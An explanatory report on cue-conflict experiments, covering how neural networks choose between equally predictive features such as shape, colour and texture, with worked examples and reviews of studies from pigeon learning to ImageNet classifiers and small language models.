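# Cue-conflict experiments: which of two equally predictive features a neural network learns to use

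## What a cue-conflict experiment tests

A cue-conflict experiment tests which property of its input a trained neural network uses to reach an answer. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes these weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Often several properties of the examples predict the answer equally well, so a network that has learned to use colour can be exactly as accurate on those examples as one that has learned to use shape. The experimenter tells the two networks apart by testing them on new inputs for which colour and shape predict different answers.

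Psychologists used related tests on pigeons and small children decades before computer scientists adopted the method. Researchers have since applied it to image classifiers, agents that learn from reward (reinforcement learning) and language models. The practical concern is that a network can pass every ordinary test and still fail when two properties that always occurred together no longer do.

### The two-by-two grid

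Suppose an experimenter trains a network on pictures of red circles, all labelled A, and blue squares, all labelled B. Colour and shape are *features*, or *cues*, which are properties of the input that can be used to predict the label. The pictures form a *confounded training set* because colour and shape always predict the same label, and either one alone is enough for a perfect score.

| | Circle | Square |
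|---|---|---|
| **Red** | Training picture, label A | Conflict: colour points to A, shape to B |
| **Blue** | Conflict: colour points to B, shape to A | Training picture, label B |

The rules "A if red, otherwise B" and "A if a circle, otherwise B" both score 100% in training. They also agree on every new red circle and blue square, so telling them apart requires inputs on which they disagree, such as a red square or a blue circle. These are called *conflict stimuli*, and they are also *out-of-distribution* inputs because neither combination appeared in training.

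Suppose the experimenter now shows the network 100 red squares and 100 blue circles. It answers A to 90 of the red squares and B to 80 of the blue circles, and these are the answers that match colour. Its *cue preference* for colour is (90 + 80) / 200, or 85%, and its preference for shape is 15%. In studies of shape, the second figure is called the *shape bias*. The competing feature needs to be named each time, because shape bias against colour and shape bias against texture are different measurements.

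The experiment needs both kinds of conflict stimulus because two other rules also fit the training pictures perfectly: "A if the picture is red or shows a circle" and "A only if it is red and shows a circle". The "or" rule gives A for both red squares and blue circles, and the "and" rule gives B for both. Under either rule, the network follows colour on half of the conflict stimuli and shape on the other half, so its preference is 50%. An experimenter who tested only red squares would mistake the "or" rule for a pure colour rule.

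The general term for this situation is *underspecification*. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues apply it to a training pipeline that can return many predictors with equally strong results on held-out data from the training domain. Held-out data are examples that the experimenter keeps back from training to check the result, and here they would be more red circles and blue squares. Even though the data don't determine which rule the network learns, the training procedure may still produce the colour rule in a thousand runs out of a thousand. It may also produce different rules in different runs. To find out which happens, the experimenter has to train the network repeatedly and run a conflict test each time.

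### Four terms that come apart

*Predictivity* is how often a feature alone gives the correct label in the training data. In the example, it is 100% for both colour and shape. If the experimenter paints one circle in ten blue and one square in ten red but still labels by shape, colour's predictivity drops to 90% while shape's stays at 100%. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, write this as ρ = Pr(*y* = sign(*z*)), where *y* is the label, either −1 or +1, and *z* is the feature's numerical value.

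*Availability*, which some papers call extractability, is how easily a network can extract and use a feature, apart from its predictivity. An experimenter could make colour more available than shape by shrinking the circles and squares to a few pixels and spreading the red or blue over the whole background. Each feature would still predict every label. Hermann and colleagues found that their networks favoured the more available of two equally predictive features, and could favour a less predictive feature if it was sufficiently more available.

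Availability cannot explain why a network relies on one feature if we judge availability by which feature the network relies on. Hermann and colleagues avoid this circularity by setting availability before training, when they generate the data, for instance by scaling up one feature's signal.

*Decodability* is how accurately a simple classifier can read a feature from a network's activations, the numbers its inner layers compute for an input. An experimenter might find that such a classifier tells circles from squares with 95% accuracy, even though the network labels every red square by its colour. The network then contains information about shape, but that information doesn't affect its answer. The classifier has to be trained on pictures in which colour and shape vary independently, because one trained only on red circles and blue squares could learn to read colour instead of shape.

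Decodability also depends on when one measures it. Hermann and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks given two equally predictive image features mostly came to represent one of them, typically the one that was easier to decode before training. Decodability in the untrained network might therefore help predict which feature the network will use, but high decodability after training is much weaker evidence of use.

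The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. In reinforcement learning it can also fix the training levels, the particular mazes or game boards the agent practises on. Both features in the example remain 100% predictive when the seed changes, but one run may produce a network that follows colour and the next a network that follows shape. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found that the bias towards shape over colour varied greatly among image classifiers that differed only in their seed and had nearly equal accuracy.

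### Confounded training and ready-made networks

The term "cue-conflict experiment" covers two designs. In the example, the experimenter builds a confounded training set and trains the network on it from scratch. Many well-known studies instead take a network already trained on natural data, usually ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and test it with conflict stimuli.

Only confounded training guarantees that the two features are equally predictive. Nobody knows exactly how often texture alone, or outline alone, would give the right label across ImageNet. If a pretrained network follows texture, texture may have been the better guide in its training photographs, or easier to extract, or both. Classifying by texture works for many photographs, as Hermann and colleagues point out, though it might label a hairless cat as an elephant. Some evidence suggests that the training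 domain matters. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that networks for ordinary photographs relied mostly on shape, networks for medical images more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture. This is roughly what one would expect if networks learn the features that are most useful in their own training data, but the test images also differed between the domains.

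Confounded training guarantees equal predictivity only for the features that the experimenter had in mind. Red circles and blue squares may also differ in brightness, area or number of corners, and a network that follows brightness will look like one that follows colour. For example, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that much of an apparent contest between colour and shape in maze-solving agents came from which image channel, red or green, each agent used to detect its goal. Equally predictive features may also differ in availability, so a result for one particular red and one size of square may not carry over to others. The networks that people actually use learned from natural data, so researchers who study them have little choice but to probe them as they are.

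### What a preference score leaves out

An average colour preference of 50% over many training runs could mean that individual networks have opposite preferences or that they have none. Suppose 100 networks are each tested on 200 conflict stimuli. If 50 of them always follow colour and 50 always follow shape, the mean preference for colour is 50%. If all 100 respond to each stimulus as if at random, the mean is again about 50%. The seed fully determines which feature a network follows in the first case but has almost no effect on its preference in the second.

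The spread between networks distinguishes the two cases. The standard deviation is 50 percentage points in the split population and about 3.5 under coin-tossing. A study that trains many networks should therefore show each network's preference, not just the mean. Real populations can be mixtures of the two cases. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents with a yellow line, then made them choose between a red and a green one. The agents with a preference divided roughly evenly between the two colors, but many others had no strong preference.

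A preference score also needs a measure of competence beside it. In the texture-shape test that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018, each picture combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, and the network can give answers that match neither. The usual score, shape bias, leaves those answers out and divides the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that this can hide poor recognition. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that scores 80% and 20%, even though the first network names neither in 90% of pictures. A rise in shape bias from one model to the next may also come from a collapse in texture recognition rather than better use of shape.

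The score also depends on which answers the experimenter permits. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and the experimenter accepts only "cat" or "dog", the network is credited with "cat" even though it would have answered "rabbit". Across a set of convolutional networks (a standard type of image classifier), Kim and colleagues report average accuracies on the 2018 test of 4% for shape and 21% for texture when every ImageNet label counts, and of 20% and 30% when only a preselected few count. Shape's share of the combined accuracy, computed from those averages, rises from 16% to 40% with no change in the networks.

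A network's failure to handle a red square is harder to detect when there are only two possible answers, as in the example of the circles and squares, because the network must still output A or B. Similarly, an agent that wanders at random in a maze with two objects will reach one of them first, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek considered each agent's preference alongside the length of its path, which averaged 4 steps for trained agents and 96 for random ones. For the circles and squares, a fair check would be to show each cue without the other, for example grey circles or patches of plain red.

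Single-cue tests also show whether a network can use the cue it doesn't prefer. Suppose a network adds up evidence, giving colour a weight of 2 and shape a weight of 1. On a red square, colour contributes +2 towards A and shape −1, so the network answers A, and it follows colour on every other conflict stimulus too. Its colour preference is 100%, the same as for a network that ignores shape. When the pictures are turned grey, the network with two weights still sorts circles from squares without error, while the network that ignores shape drops to chance. Burgert and colleagues argue on similar grounds that preference under conflict is not the same as reliance, because a network may follow a cue that is simply more conspicuous in the test picture. They propose removing one feature at a time and measuring how far accuracy falls. This is a good measure of reliance, but it cannot replace the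 conflict test for finding out which answer a network gives when the cues disagree.

### Origins in animal learning and child psychology

The idea that redundant cues compete is much older than deep learning. Pavlov described *overshadowing* in 1927: when two cues both announce the same outcome, an animal learns less about either than it would if that cue were alone. In *blocking*, which Kamin reported in 1969, an animal that has already learned one cue learns little about a second one that the experimenter adds later. Miller and Shettleworth, in *Learning About Environmental Geometry*, explain both through the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, in which cues share a limited amount of associative strength. On each trial a cue's strength *V* changes by

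Δ*V* = αβ(λ − Σ*V*),

where α is the salience of the cue, β a learning rate, λ the most that the outcome can support, and Σ*V* the summed strength of all cues present. Let β and λ be 1, and give colour a salience of 0.3 and shape 0.1. After one trial their strengths are 0.3 and 0.1, after two 0.48 and 0.16, and in the end 0.75 and 0.25. Either cue alone would have reached 1. The two are equally predictive throughout, and salience alone settles the division.

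How salient a cue is depends on the learner. Older work cited in *Extremely low frequency magnetic field distracts zebrafish from a visual cognitive task* found that when quail and rats fell ill after drinking dyed, flavoured water, the quail responded to the colour and the rats to the flavour.

A 1961 experiment by George Reynolds comes very close to the two-by-two grid. According to Vila and Monroy (2015), in *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*, Reynolds rewarded two pigeons for pecking at a white triangle on a red background and never for pecking at a white circle on a green background. He then presented the shapes and colours separately. One bird pecked mostly at the triangle, the other mostly at the red. Two birds is a very small sample, and later experiments complicated the result. In 1976 Wilkie and Masson measured how quickly pigeons then learned a new task with each element,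 and concluded that the birds had learned about both. In an experiment reported in *Multiple Feature Use in Pigeons' Category Discrimination* (Lea, Pothos and colleagues, 2018), either hue or diameter was enough to tell the categories apart, and every bird used both.

The term "shape bias" comes from research on how children learn words. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed children a wooden object, called it a "dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. According to Scientific American, some of the other objects had the same shape as the original but a different size, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape. *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, a review of thirty years of such studies by Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, reports that by about the age of two, children systematically extended the word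 to the object of the same shape.

A single dax is a confounded training set, since its shape, size and material all go with the new word. But children, like ready-made networks, have already learned things that the experimenter did not control. Kucker and colleagues note that the size of a child's vocabulary predicts the shape bias better than age does. The wording of the question also matters. Hearing "some dax" instead of "a dax" makes English-speaking children more likely to go by material if what they are shown is not solid. In 2017, Ritter and colleagues applied the procedure to neural networks, using photographs of objects from the children's studies and testing shape against colour.

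## Shape against colour in networks trained for one-shot word learning

Ritter and colleagues gave their networks a task called *one-shot word learning*. A network receives a few pictures, each with a new label (the *support set*), and has to choose one of those labels for another picture (the *probe*). If one support picture matches the probe in shape and another matches it in colour, the choice of label shows which feature the network follows.

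### Learning a label from one picture

Their simpler system combines an image classifier with a nearest-neighbour rule. The classifier is Inception, a convolutional network that has already learned to sort ImageNet photographs into categories. For each picture *x* it computes a list of numbers *h*(*x*), the activations just before its final classification step. The rule then gives the probe *x̂* the label of the support picture whose list is closest to the probe's:

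*ŷ* = *y*ₖ, where *k* is the value of *i* that minimises *d*(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *h*(*x̂*)),

and *d* is the distance between two lists. If the probe lies at a distance of 3 from the picture with the same shape and 5 from the picture with the same colour, it gets the label of the first. No weights change when the system meets a new word, so any preference for shape has to come from Inception's features. With cosine distance, the system chose the right label in 87.6% of one-shot trials on ImageNet pictures.

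The other system is a *Matching Network*, a design from 2016 that trains on the one-shot task itself. It takes Inception's features as input and adjusts each picture's features in the light of the other pictures in the support set. Each support picture then gets a weight

*a*ᵢ = exp(*c*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*c*ⱼ),

where *c*ᵢ is the cosine similarity between the probe's features and those of support picture *i*. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40. During training, the program reshuffles the labels after every update, so a label that meant "dog" on one step may mean "teapot" on the next. A network cannot succeed by memorising which label goes with which category and has to compare the probe with the pictures in front of it. Matching Networks reached 93.2% on the ImageNet trials.

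### The triples

Ritter and colleagues tested both systems on triples of pictures. Each triple has a probe, a *shape match* with the probe's shape but a different colour, and a *colour match* with the probe's colour but a different shape. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two definitions, but its formula and examples follow the definitions above.) The shape bias, always measured here against colour, is the share of probes to which a system gives the shape match's label.

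The controlled set has 50 triples, made by photographing only 10 triples of objects on 5 backgrounds each. Linda Smith, one of the psychologists behind the 1988 "dax" study, supplied the photographs, which control for object size and background.

The second set has 30 triples that one of the researchers collected from Google Image Search in about two days. Each image shows a single object on a white background. In one triple, the probe is a silver tuning fork, the colour match is a silver guitar capo and the shape match is a black tuning fork. This example shows a weakness of the set, because the two tuning forks share parts and a finish as well as an outline, and a network could pair them on any of those grounds.

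### What the networks chose

| Shape bias (against colour) | Controlled set, 50 triples | Web set, 30 triples |
|---|---|---|
| One Inception network | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| One Matching Network | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 15 Inception networks, start of training: mean (standard deviation) | 0.448 (0.084) | 0.593 (0.073) |
| 15 Inception networks, end of training: mean (standard deviation) | 0.628 (0.049) | 0.958 (0.037) |

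The 15 networks differed only in their seed. All of them developed a preference for shape long before training finished, though the strength of that preference varied with the seed.

The choice of test pictures mattered far more. The two means differ by 0.33 at the end of training, nearly seven times the standard deviation between seeds on the controlled set. Ritter and colleagues attribute this gap to the greater variety of backgrounds in the controlled set and of objects in the web set. Early in training, the networks leaned slightly towards colour on the controlled triples and towards shape on the web triples, so 0.5 is not a neutral baseline for either set.

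During a single training run, a network's shape bias rose and fell by up to three standard deviations, but the Matching Networks' bias stayed constant. Each Matching Network took its features from an Inception network with frozen weights. Across 45 such pairs, the Matching Network's shape bias followed that of its Inception network, with no significant difference (*p* = 0.167). A preference in one component can therefore pass unchanged into a larger system, even when the rest of that system is trained separately.

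Across the 15 Inception networks, whose accuracy was nearly equal, the correlation between accuracy and shape bias was 0.15 on the controlled set and −0.06 on the web set, neither significant. With 15 networks, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, since a measured correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. But it is enough to support Ritter and colleagues' practical warning that someone who needs a network to sort fruit by colour cannot tell from its accuracy how strong its shape bias is.

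### How much the seed explains

Ritter and colleagues conclude from the variation between seeds that otherwise identical networks reach qualitatively different solutions. A spread of 0.049 on 50 triples is about two and a half triples, and a spread of 0.037 on the web set is about one of its 30 triples. These numbers are small, so the spread needs to be compared with what chance alone would produce.

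If a network chooses shape with probability *p* on each of *n* independent triples, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.628 and *n* = 50 this is 0.068, more than the reported spread, and for the web set it is 0.037, the same as the reported spread. Fifteen networks with the same underlying preference, each tested on its own random draw of triples, would therefore have differed at least as much as these did.

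However, all the networks were tested on the same triples rather than on separate draws, and a trained network gives the same answer to the same triple every time. If one network scores 0.58 and another 0.68, their answers differ on at least five triples. An unusually easy or hard set of triples would also tend to shift all the scores together, which doesn't add to the spread between networks. So the comparison with 0.068 doesn't show that the differences are unreal, but it leaves open whether a network that chose shape more often on these 50 triples would also do so on others.

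The published mean and standard deviation are not enough to tell whether some seeds produce networks with a stronger general preference for shape. Suppose that every network chooses shape on 19 of the 50 triples and colour on 6, and that on the remaining 25 the seed determines each choice independently, with shape and colour equally likely. The mean is then (19 + 12.5)/50 = 0.63 and the standard deviation √(25 × 0.25)/50 = 0.05, almost exactly the reported values, although no network has a stronger general preference for shape than any other. A population in which networks do differ in this preference could give the same two figures.

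The 50 triples carry less information than 50 independent ones, because a network that matches a set of objects by shape on one of the 5 backgrounds will probably do the same on the others. If the background made no difference at all, there would be 10 independent triples and the standard error would be 0.15. A single set of objects could then account for the whole spread between networks. If half the networks matched that set by shape on all 5 backgrounds, the other half matched it by colour, and all the networks made the same choices on the other 45 triples, the standard deviation would again be 0.05. Clustering is also a common problem in language model tests, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports standard errors that more than triple once the calculation allows for related questions. Intervals based on the standard error are also unreliable for small test sets. On the web set,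 two standard errors above the mean would be a shape bias of 1.03, which is impossible, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals below a few hundred test items.

Networks trained from different seeds often differ in accuracy on one test but score about the same on another. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths, changing only the seed, and split the test pictures into two halves. Among fully trained networks, the best quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. The spread in test accuracy was 0.149 percentage points, close to the 0.145 predicted by treating each network's errors as independent from picture to picture, so nearly all of the apparent difference in quality between seeds was luck with particular pictures.

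This result may not carry over to shape bias. Jordan found real differences between seeds when the test pictures came from a different distribution than the training pictures, and matching unfamiliar objects differs greatly from ImageNet classification. Training pushes every network towards the right answer on ordinary photographs, but it does not penalise matching by colour instead of shape. This gives some reason to expect real variation between seeds in shape bias, though the 50 triples are too few to measure it.

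The Matching Networks don't help decide this, because they were given the same triples through the same frozen features. The fluctuation during training weakens the case for a stable effect of the seed, since part of the final spread may depend on when training stopped. A better check would be to split the objects into two groups, keeping all 5 backgrounds of each object together, and test whether the networks with the highest shape bias on one group also have the highest on the other. Ritter and colleagues suggest training several seeds and keeping the one with the preferred bias, but that choice will not carry over to new objects if the seeds differ only on particular pictures.

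### Where the preference for shape comes from

ImageNet has many categories defined by shape and few defined by colour, so the training data could explain the result even if the network's design played no part. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, tested this with an agent that learned words by reward in a simulated room. On each trial the agent received one word, saw two objects, and had to walk up to the object that the word described. Some words always meant a colour and others always meant a shape. A few words were ambiguous. For example, "dax" always appeared with a black pencil, and the agent saw no other pencils or black objects in training. In the conflict test it received "dax" and had to choose between, say, a blue pencil and a black fork.

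An agent that had learned 8 colour words and no shape words chose by colour, and so did an agent that had learned 8 of each. A clear shape bias against colour appeared only when the agent learned 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that the agent favours colour after balanced training because it receives colour directly, in the red, green and blue values of each pixel, but has to work out shape from many pixels together. They conclude that the shape bias in ImageNet networks probably comes from the training categories and not from convolutional architecture. Ritter and colleagues had named both as causes. The agents' results are averages over the best 5 of 16 runs, which differed in training settings as well as seed, so they don't isolate the effect of the seed.

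A network can need very little shape-based experience to learn a preference for shape. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, trained networks to name artificial objects by shape while colour and texture varied at random, so only shape predicted the name. They then tested whether the networks would carry this preference over to new objects. They showed each network an object with an unfamiliar shape, colour and texture, followed by three more objects, one matching the first in shape, one in colour and one in texture. They counted the object whose activations were most similar to those of the first as the network's choice. With three options, chance was about 33%.

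A small network that received shape, colour and texture as three separate strings of 20 binary digits needed 3 examples of each of 4 categories to develop a shape preference. After those 12 objects it chose the shape match in 80% of trials, compared with 35% before training. A small convolutional network that had to find the shapes in images needed 6 examples of each of 8 categories to reach 75%. Feinman and Lake then trained the same kind of convolutional network to name objects by colour. Three examples of each of 2 categories, or 6 images, produced a colour preference of 73%, whereas the shape preference had taken 48 images. They explain the difference much as Hill and colleagues do, by noting that one pixel is enough to identify a colour. In this report's terms, colour was more available than shape in these images, and the network trained on shape learned to prefer it only because the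 labels made it the better predictor.

Each of these figures is an average over 10 seeds, reported without the spread. In a further experiment, Feinman and Lake followed 20 seeds through early training, with names for shapes, colours and textures in a ratio of 60 to 20 to 20. Networks that learned shape-based names faster also showed a larger increase in shape choices on the test with new objects (*r* = 0.76). Chance variation in the test pictures would not produce such a correlation, so the networks themselves differed at this stage. This fits Jordan's finding that seeds differed in accuracy after short training, but that these differences almost vanished after long training. The correlation does not show that fully trained networks would still differ in shape bias.

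The way a learner has to use words may also affect whether it develops a shape bias. In *The Emergence of the Shape Bias Results from Communicative Efficiency* (Portelance, Frank and colleagues, 2021), pairs of networks invented a language. A speaker saw an object and sent a message, and a listener used the message to pick out the same object, seen from another angle, from a set of four. In some games the four objects differed only in shape, so a message about colour was useless. The networks developed a shape bias because they needed to tell shapes apart, even though the vision module that supplied their input mainly encoded local features such as colour.

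The 2017 result may show only that colour competes weakly with shape in networks trained on ImageNet. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) make this point in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. They ran a similar test but replaced colour with texture, towards which ImageNet networks had shown a strong bias. They used 33,600 triples instead of 50, and also tested 10 untrained networks of each of two designs. Untrained convolutional networks favoured shape over texture quite strongly, with little variation between seeds. Feinman and Lake had also found a shape bias in an untrained network when texture was part of the ordinary picture, so they moved texture to a separate image channel. A shape bias in a trained network is therefore evidence of learning only if it exceeds the bias of the same network before training.

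### New words for language models

A language model that learns from text alone can learn which shape goes with which noun, but it's less clear whether it learns that nouns in general group objects by shape. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". The shape word "mundi" always accompanies "blicket", while the colour word "zeppo" and the texture word "frell" vary from one blicket to the next. The 120 training runs covered eight versions of the training text, three model sizes and five seeds. Every model trained on the standard text chose the right shape word for nouns from its training, but all the models performed at about chance on new nouns.

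The result on new nouns is less informative than it looks, because the main test gave the model an unfamiliar noun without any example of its use, then asked which of two shape words belonged to it. Even a learner certain that nouns refer to shape would have had to guess which shape. Cacioli also ran a fairer test, which first showed the model one sentence describing the new object. The correct shape word then rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28, but it rose almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had apparently become more likely to repeat a recent word without linking it to the noun. They were still at a disadvantage in this test, because training had never adjusted the numbers that represent the new nouns, and the models could barely tell the nouns apart.

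Larger models that take both pictures and text can learn a new word from a single labelled picture in the prompt. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, showed five such models a picture of an object with an invented name, followed by an altered version of the picture. The models rated from 1 to 7 whether both objects could have that name. Across 90 objects, four of the five models gave ratings close to 7 when the colour was shifted, while ratings fell to between 1 and 2 when the object had lost many of its parts. The fifth model, Molmo2, gave ratings below 5 for changes of colour.

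No picture set shape against colour, so this result only suggests a bias towards shape. The size of the drop depends on how large each alteration is, and a colour filter and a missing limb can't be compared on a common scale. A model that gives colour little weight would produce the same ratings as one that is merely insensitive to modest changes of hue. A direct comparison would need the forced choice that Ritter and colleagues used, between a recoloured object and a reshaped one.

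The models' ratings also reflect a tendency to agree. By the tenth step of deforming an object or removing its parts, 30 human participants gave average ratings below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. Tür and colleagues then showed one model, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of entirely different objects. It gave 30% of the pairs a rating of 6, meaning that both objects could have the same name.

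## Texture against shape in ImageNet classifiers

The ImageNet networks that Ritter and colleagues tested mostly relied on shape rather than colour. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested shape against texture instead, and found that similar networks mostly relied on texture. Its images became the standard test of shape bias, defined here as a preference for shape over texture. Since 2025, several groups have disputed what the test measures.

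### Making the conflict pictures

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background, 10 for each of 16 categories such as cat, bear and bottle. They also collected 48 photographs of textures, 3 per category. For an animal, the texture is usually a patch of skin or fur. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its texture is a photograph of many bottles side by side. The researchers replaced any photograph that at least one of the four networks in the study misclassified.

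They combined the photographs by *style transfer*, a method that adjusts the pixels of a new picture until it meets two conditions. Both conditions use the activations of a network trained to recognise images. First, the activations in a deep layer must match those for the object photograph at each position, which preserves the object's contours. Second, the new picture must match the texture photograph in its Gram matrix,

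*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ *F*ⱼₖ,

where *F*ᵢₖ is the activation of feature detector *i* at position *k*. This matrix records which detectors respond together, but the sum over positions discards where they do so. Matching it to a photograph of elephant skin therefore spreads wrinkles over the picture without drawing an elephant.

The set has 1,280 pictures, five for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of shape and texture categories. Shape and texture come from the same category in 80 of them, which leaves 1,200 conflict stimuli. In the best-known example, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified a photograph of a cat as a tabby with 71% probability. When the cat's texture was replaced with elephant skin, the network's top prediction was "Indian elephant", at 64%, and none of its top three predictions was a cat.

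### What people and networks chose

Ten people saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Geirhos and colleagues mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels to the same 16 categories. Shape bias is again the share of shape answers among answers that match either cue.

| | Shape bias (against texture) |
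|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match the shape or the texture, and many answers match neither. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a ResNet-50 whose answer matched the shape in 11.7% of pictures and the texture in 48.4%. Its shape bias is 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, which leaves out the roughly 40% of pictures where its answer matched neither.

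Four separately trained versions of ResNet-50 in these two papers have shape biases between 19.5% and 23.2%. They differ in seed and slightly in design and training code. Four networks is a small sample, but it shows no sign that the seed determines whether a network relies more on texture or shape.

Geirhos and colleagues also told another ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture's category. These people still showed a substantial shape bias, which the researchers took as evidence that people find it very hard to disregard shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith reanalysed the data and found that this group had identified the texture in only 14.2% of pictures, compared with the 6.25% expected from guessing. So people may also have chosen shape because they could not tell what many of the textures were.

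### Retraining on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks followed texture because texture was enough to classify ImageNet photographs. To test this, they made a version of ImageNet in which texture was useless for classification, by repainting each photograph in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used to make the conflict pictures, so that a network trained on the repainted photographs could not do well on the conflict pictures merely by getting used to one method's artefacts.

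Training on these pictures raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, so the new training reversed an existing texture bias. The same architecture can evidently learn to classify by either shape or texture.

This experiment changed how predictive texture was, so it doesn't show which cue a network would choose if both were equally predictive. Ordinary ImageNet doesn't show this either, because nobody has equalised the two cues there. Geirhos and colleagues measured how well networks can classify images from very local information, using BagNets, which can only combine evidence from small patches. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of stylised ones. A full ResNet-50 trained and tested on stylised pictures reached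 79.0%. These figures suggest that texture and shape are both highly predictive on ImageNet. They can't establish which is more predictive, because each figure depends on what a particular network was able to extract, and a 9 × 9 patch can contain a bit of contour as well as texture.

The paper's full title also claims that a stronger shape bias improves accuracy. A network trained on ordinary and stylised pictures together, then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, classified slightly more ImageNet photographs correctly than the standard ResNet-50 (76.7% against 76.1%). But Kim and colleagues later measured a shape bias of 22.9% in the fine-tuned network and 22.2% in the standard one. The fine-tuned network had lost almost all of its added preference for shape, so that preference can hardly explain the gain in accuracy.

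### Augmentation, architecture and the training data

Networks usually train on altered copies of photographs, a practice called *data augmentation*. The standard alteration for ImageNet is a random crop that may keep as little as 8% of the picture's area. A crop that small can show a patch of a dog's fur without any of its outline, which makes shape a less reliable guide than it is in the full photograph. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that a ResNet-50 trained on centre crops had a shape bias of 28.4%, compared with 19.5% for random crops. The three other architectures they tried also had a higher shape bias with centre crops.

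They then added distortions that damage texture more than outline, and the effects accumulated. Each row of this table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (against texture) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 73.5% |
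| Distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 22.4% to 30.5% over the same steps, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points. One would expect such a loss if texture is useful on ImageNet, although smaller changes in cropping and distortion can also affect accuracy for other reasons.

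Changes to the architecture had much less effect. Replacing convolution with attention, which transformers use to combine distant parts of an input, gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matched convolutional network. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. The training objective mattered somewhat more. SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images, had a shape bias of 37.0%, but a network trained on labels with the same augmentation reached 40.4%, so augmentation probably accounts for most of SimCLR's advantage.

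Hermann, Chen and Kornblith conclude that the statistics of the training data are the most important factor in whether a network favors texture or shape. Their experiments support this for networks of ordinary design, but architecture can matter when it restricts how much of an image a network can process at once. The BagNet with the smallest patches had a shape bias of only 6.5% in Kim and colleagues' measurements, compared with 50% for InceptionV3, a conventional network.

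Texture is not always easier to learn than shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained networks from scratch on Navon figures, which are large letters built from many small copies of another letter. Some networks had to name the large letter (the shape) and others the small one (the texture), and both tasks could be solved perfectly. ResNet-50 and AlexNet learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn it. However, each network had only one useful cue, so the experiment compares how easily networks learn each cue alone, not which cue they use when both predict the label.

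How easily shape and texture could be decoded from a network's features did not reliably predict which cue the network used. Simple classifiers applied to AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6%. Yet AlexNet itself, trained on centre crops, chose shape in only 37.5% of the answers that matched either cue. For ResNet-50, the classifiers identified the shape in 66.2% of pictures and the texture in 80.9%, and the network did prefer texture. In both networks shape became harder to decode in later layers, which suggests that the final stages of classification discard some shape information.

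Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that architecture causes the texture bias. Kayyam trained small networks on squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots, so that shape and texture were equally predictive. This design avoids the main weakness of the ImageNet evidence. In results averaged over 10 runs, the networks classified test pictures with swapped patterns by texture. But a transformer and a plain fully connected network did the same, even though the latter has no convolutions. The experiment also used only one pair of shapes and one pair of patterns, at 28 × 28 pixels. In controlled training on other synthetic images, networks have relied more on shape than on texture.

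### Flaws in the conflict pictures

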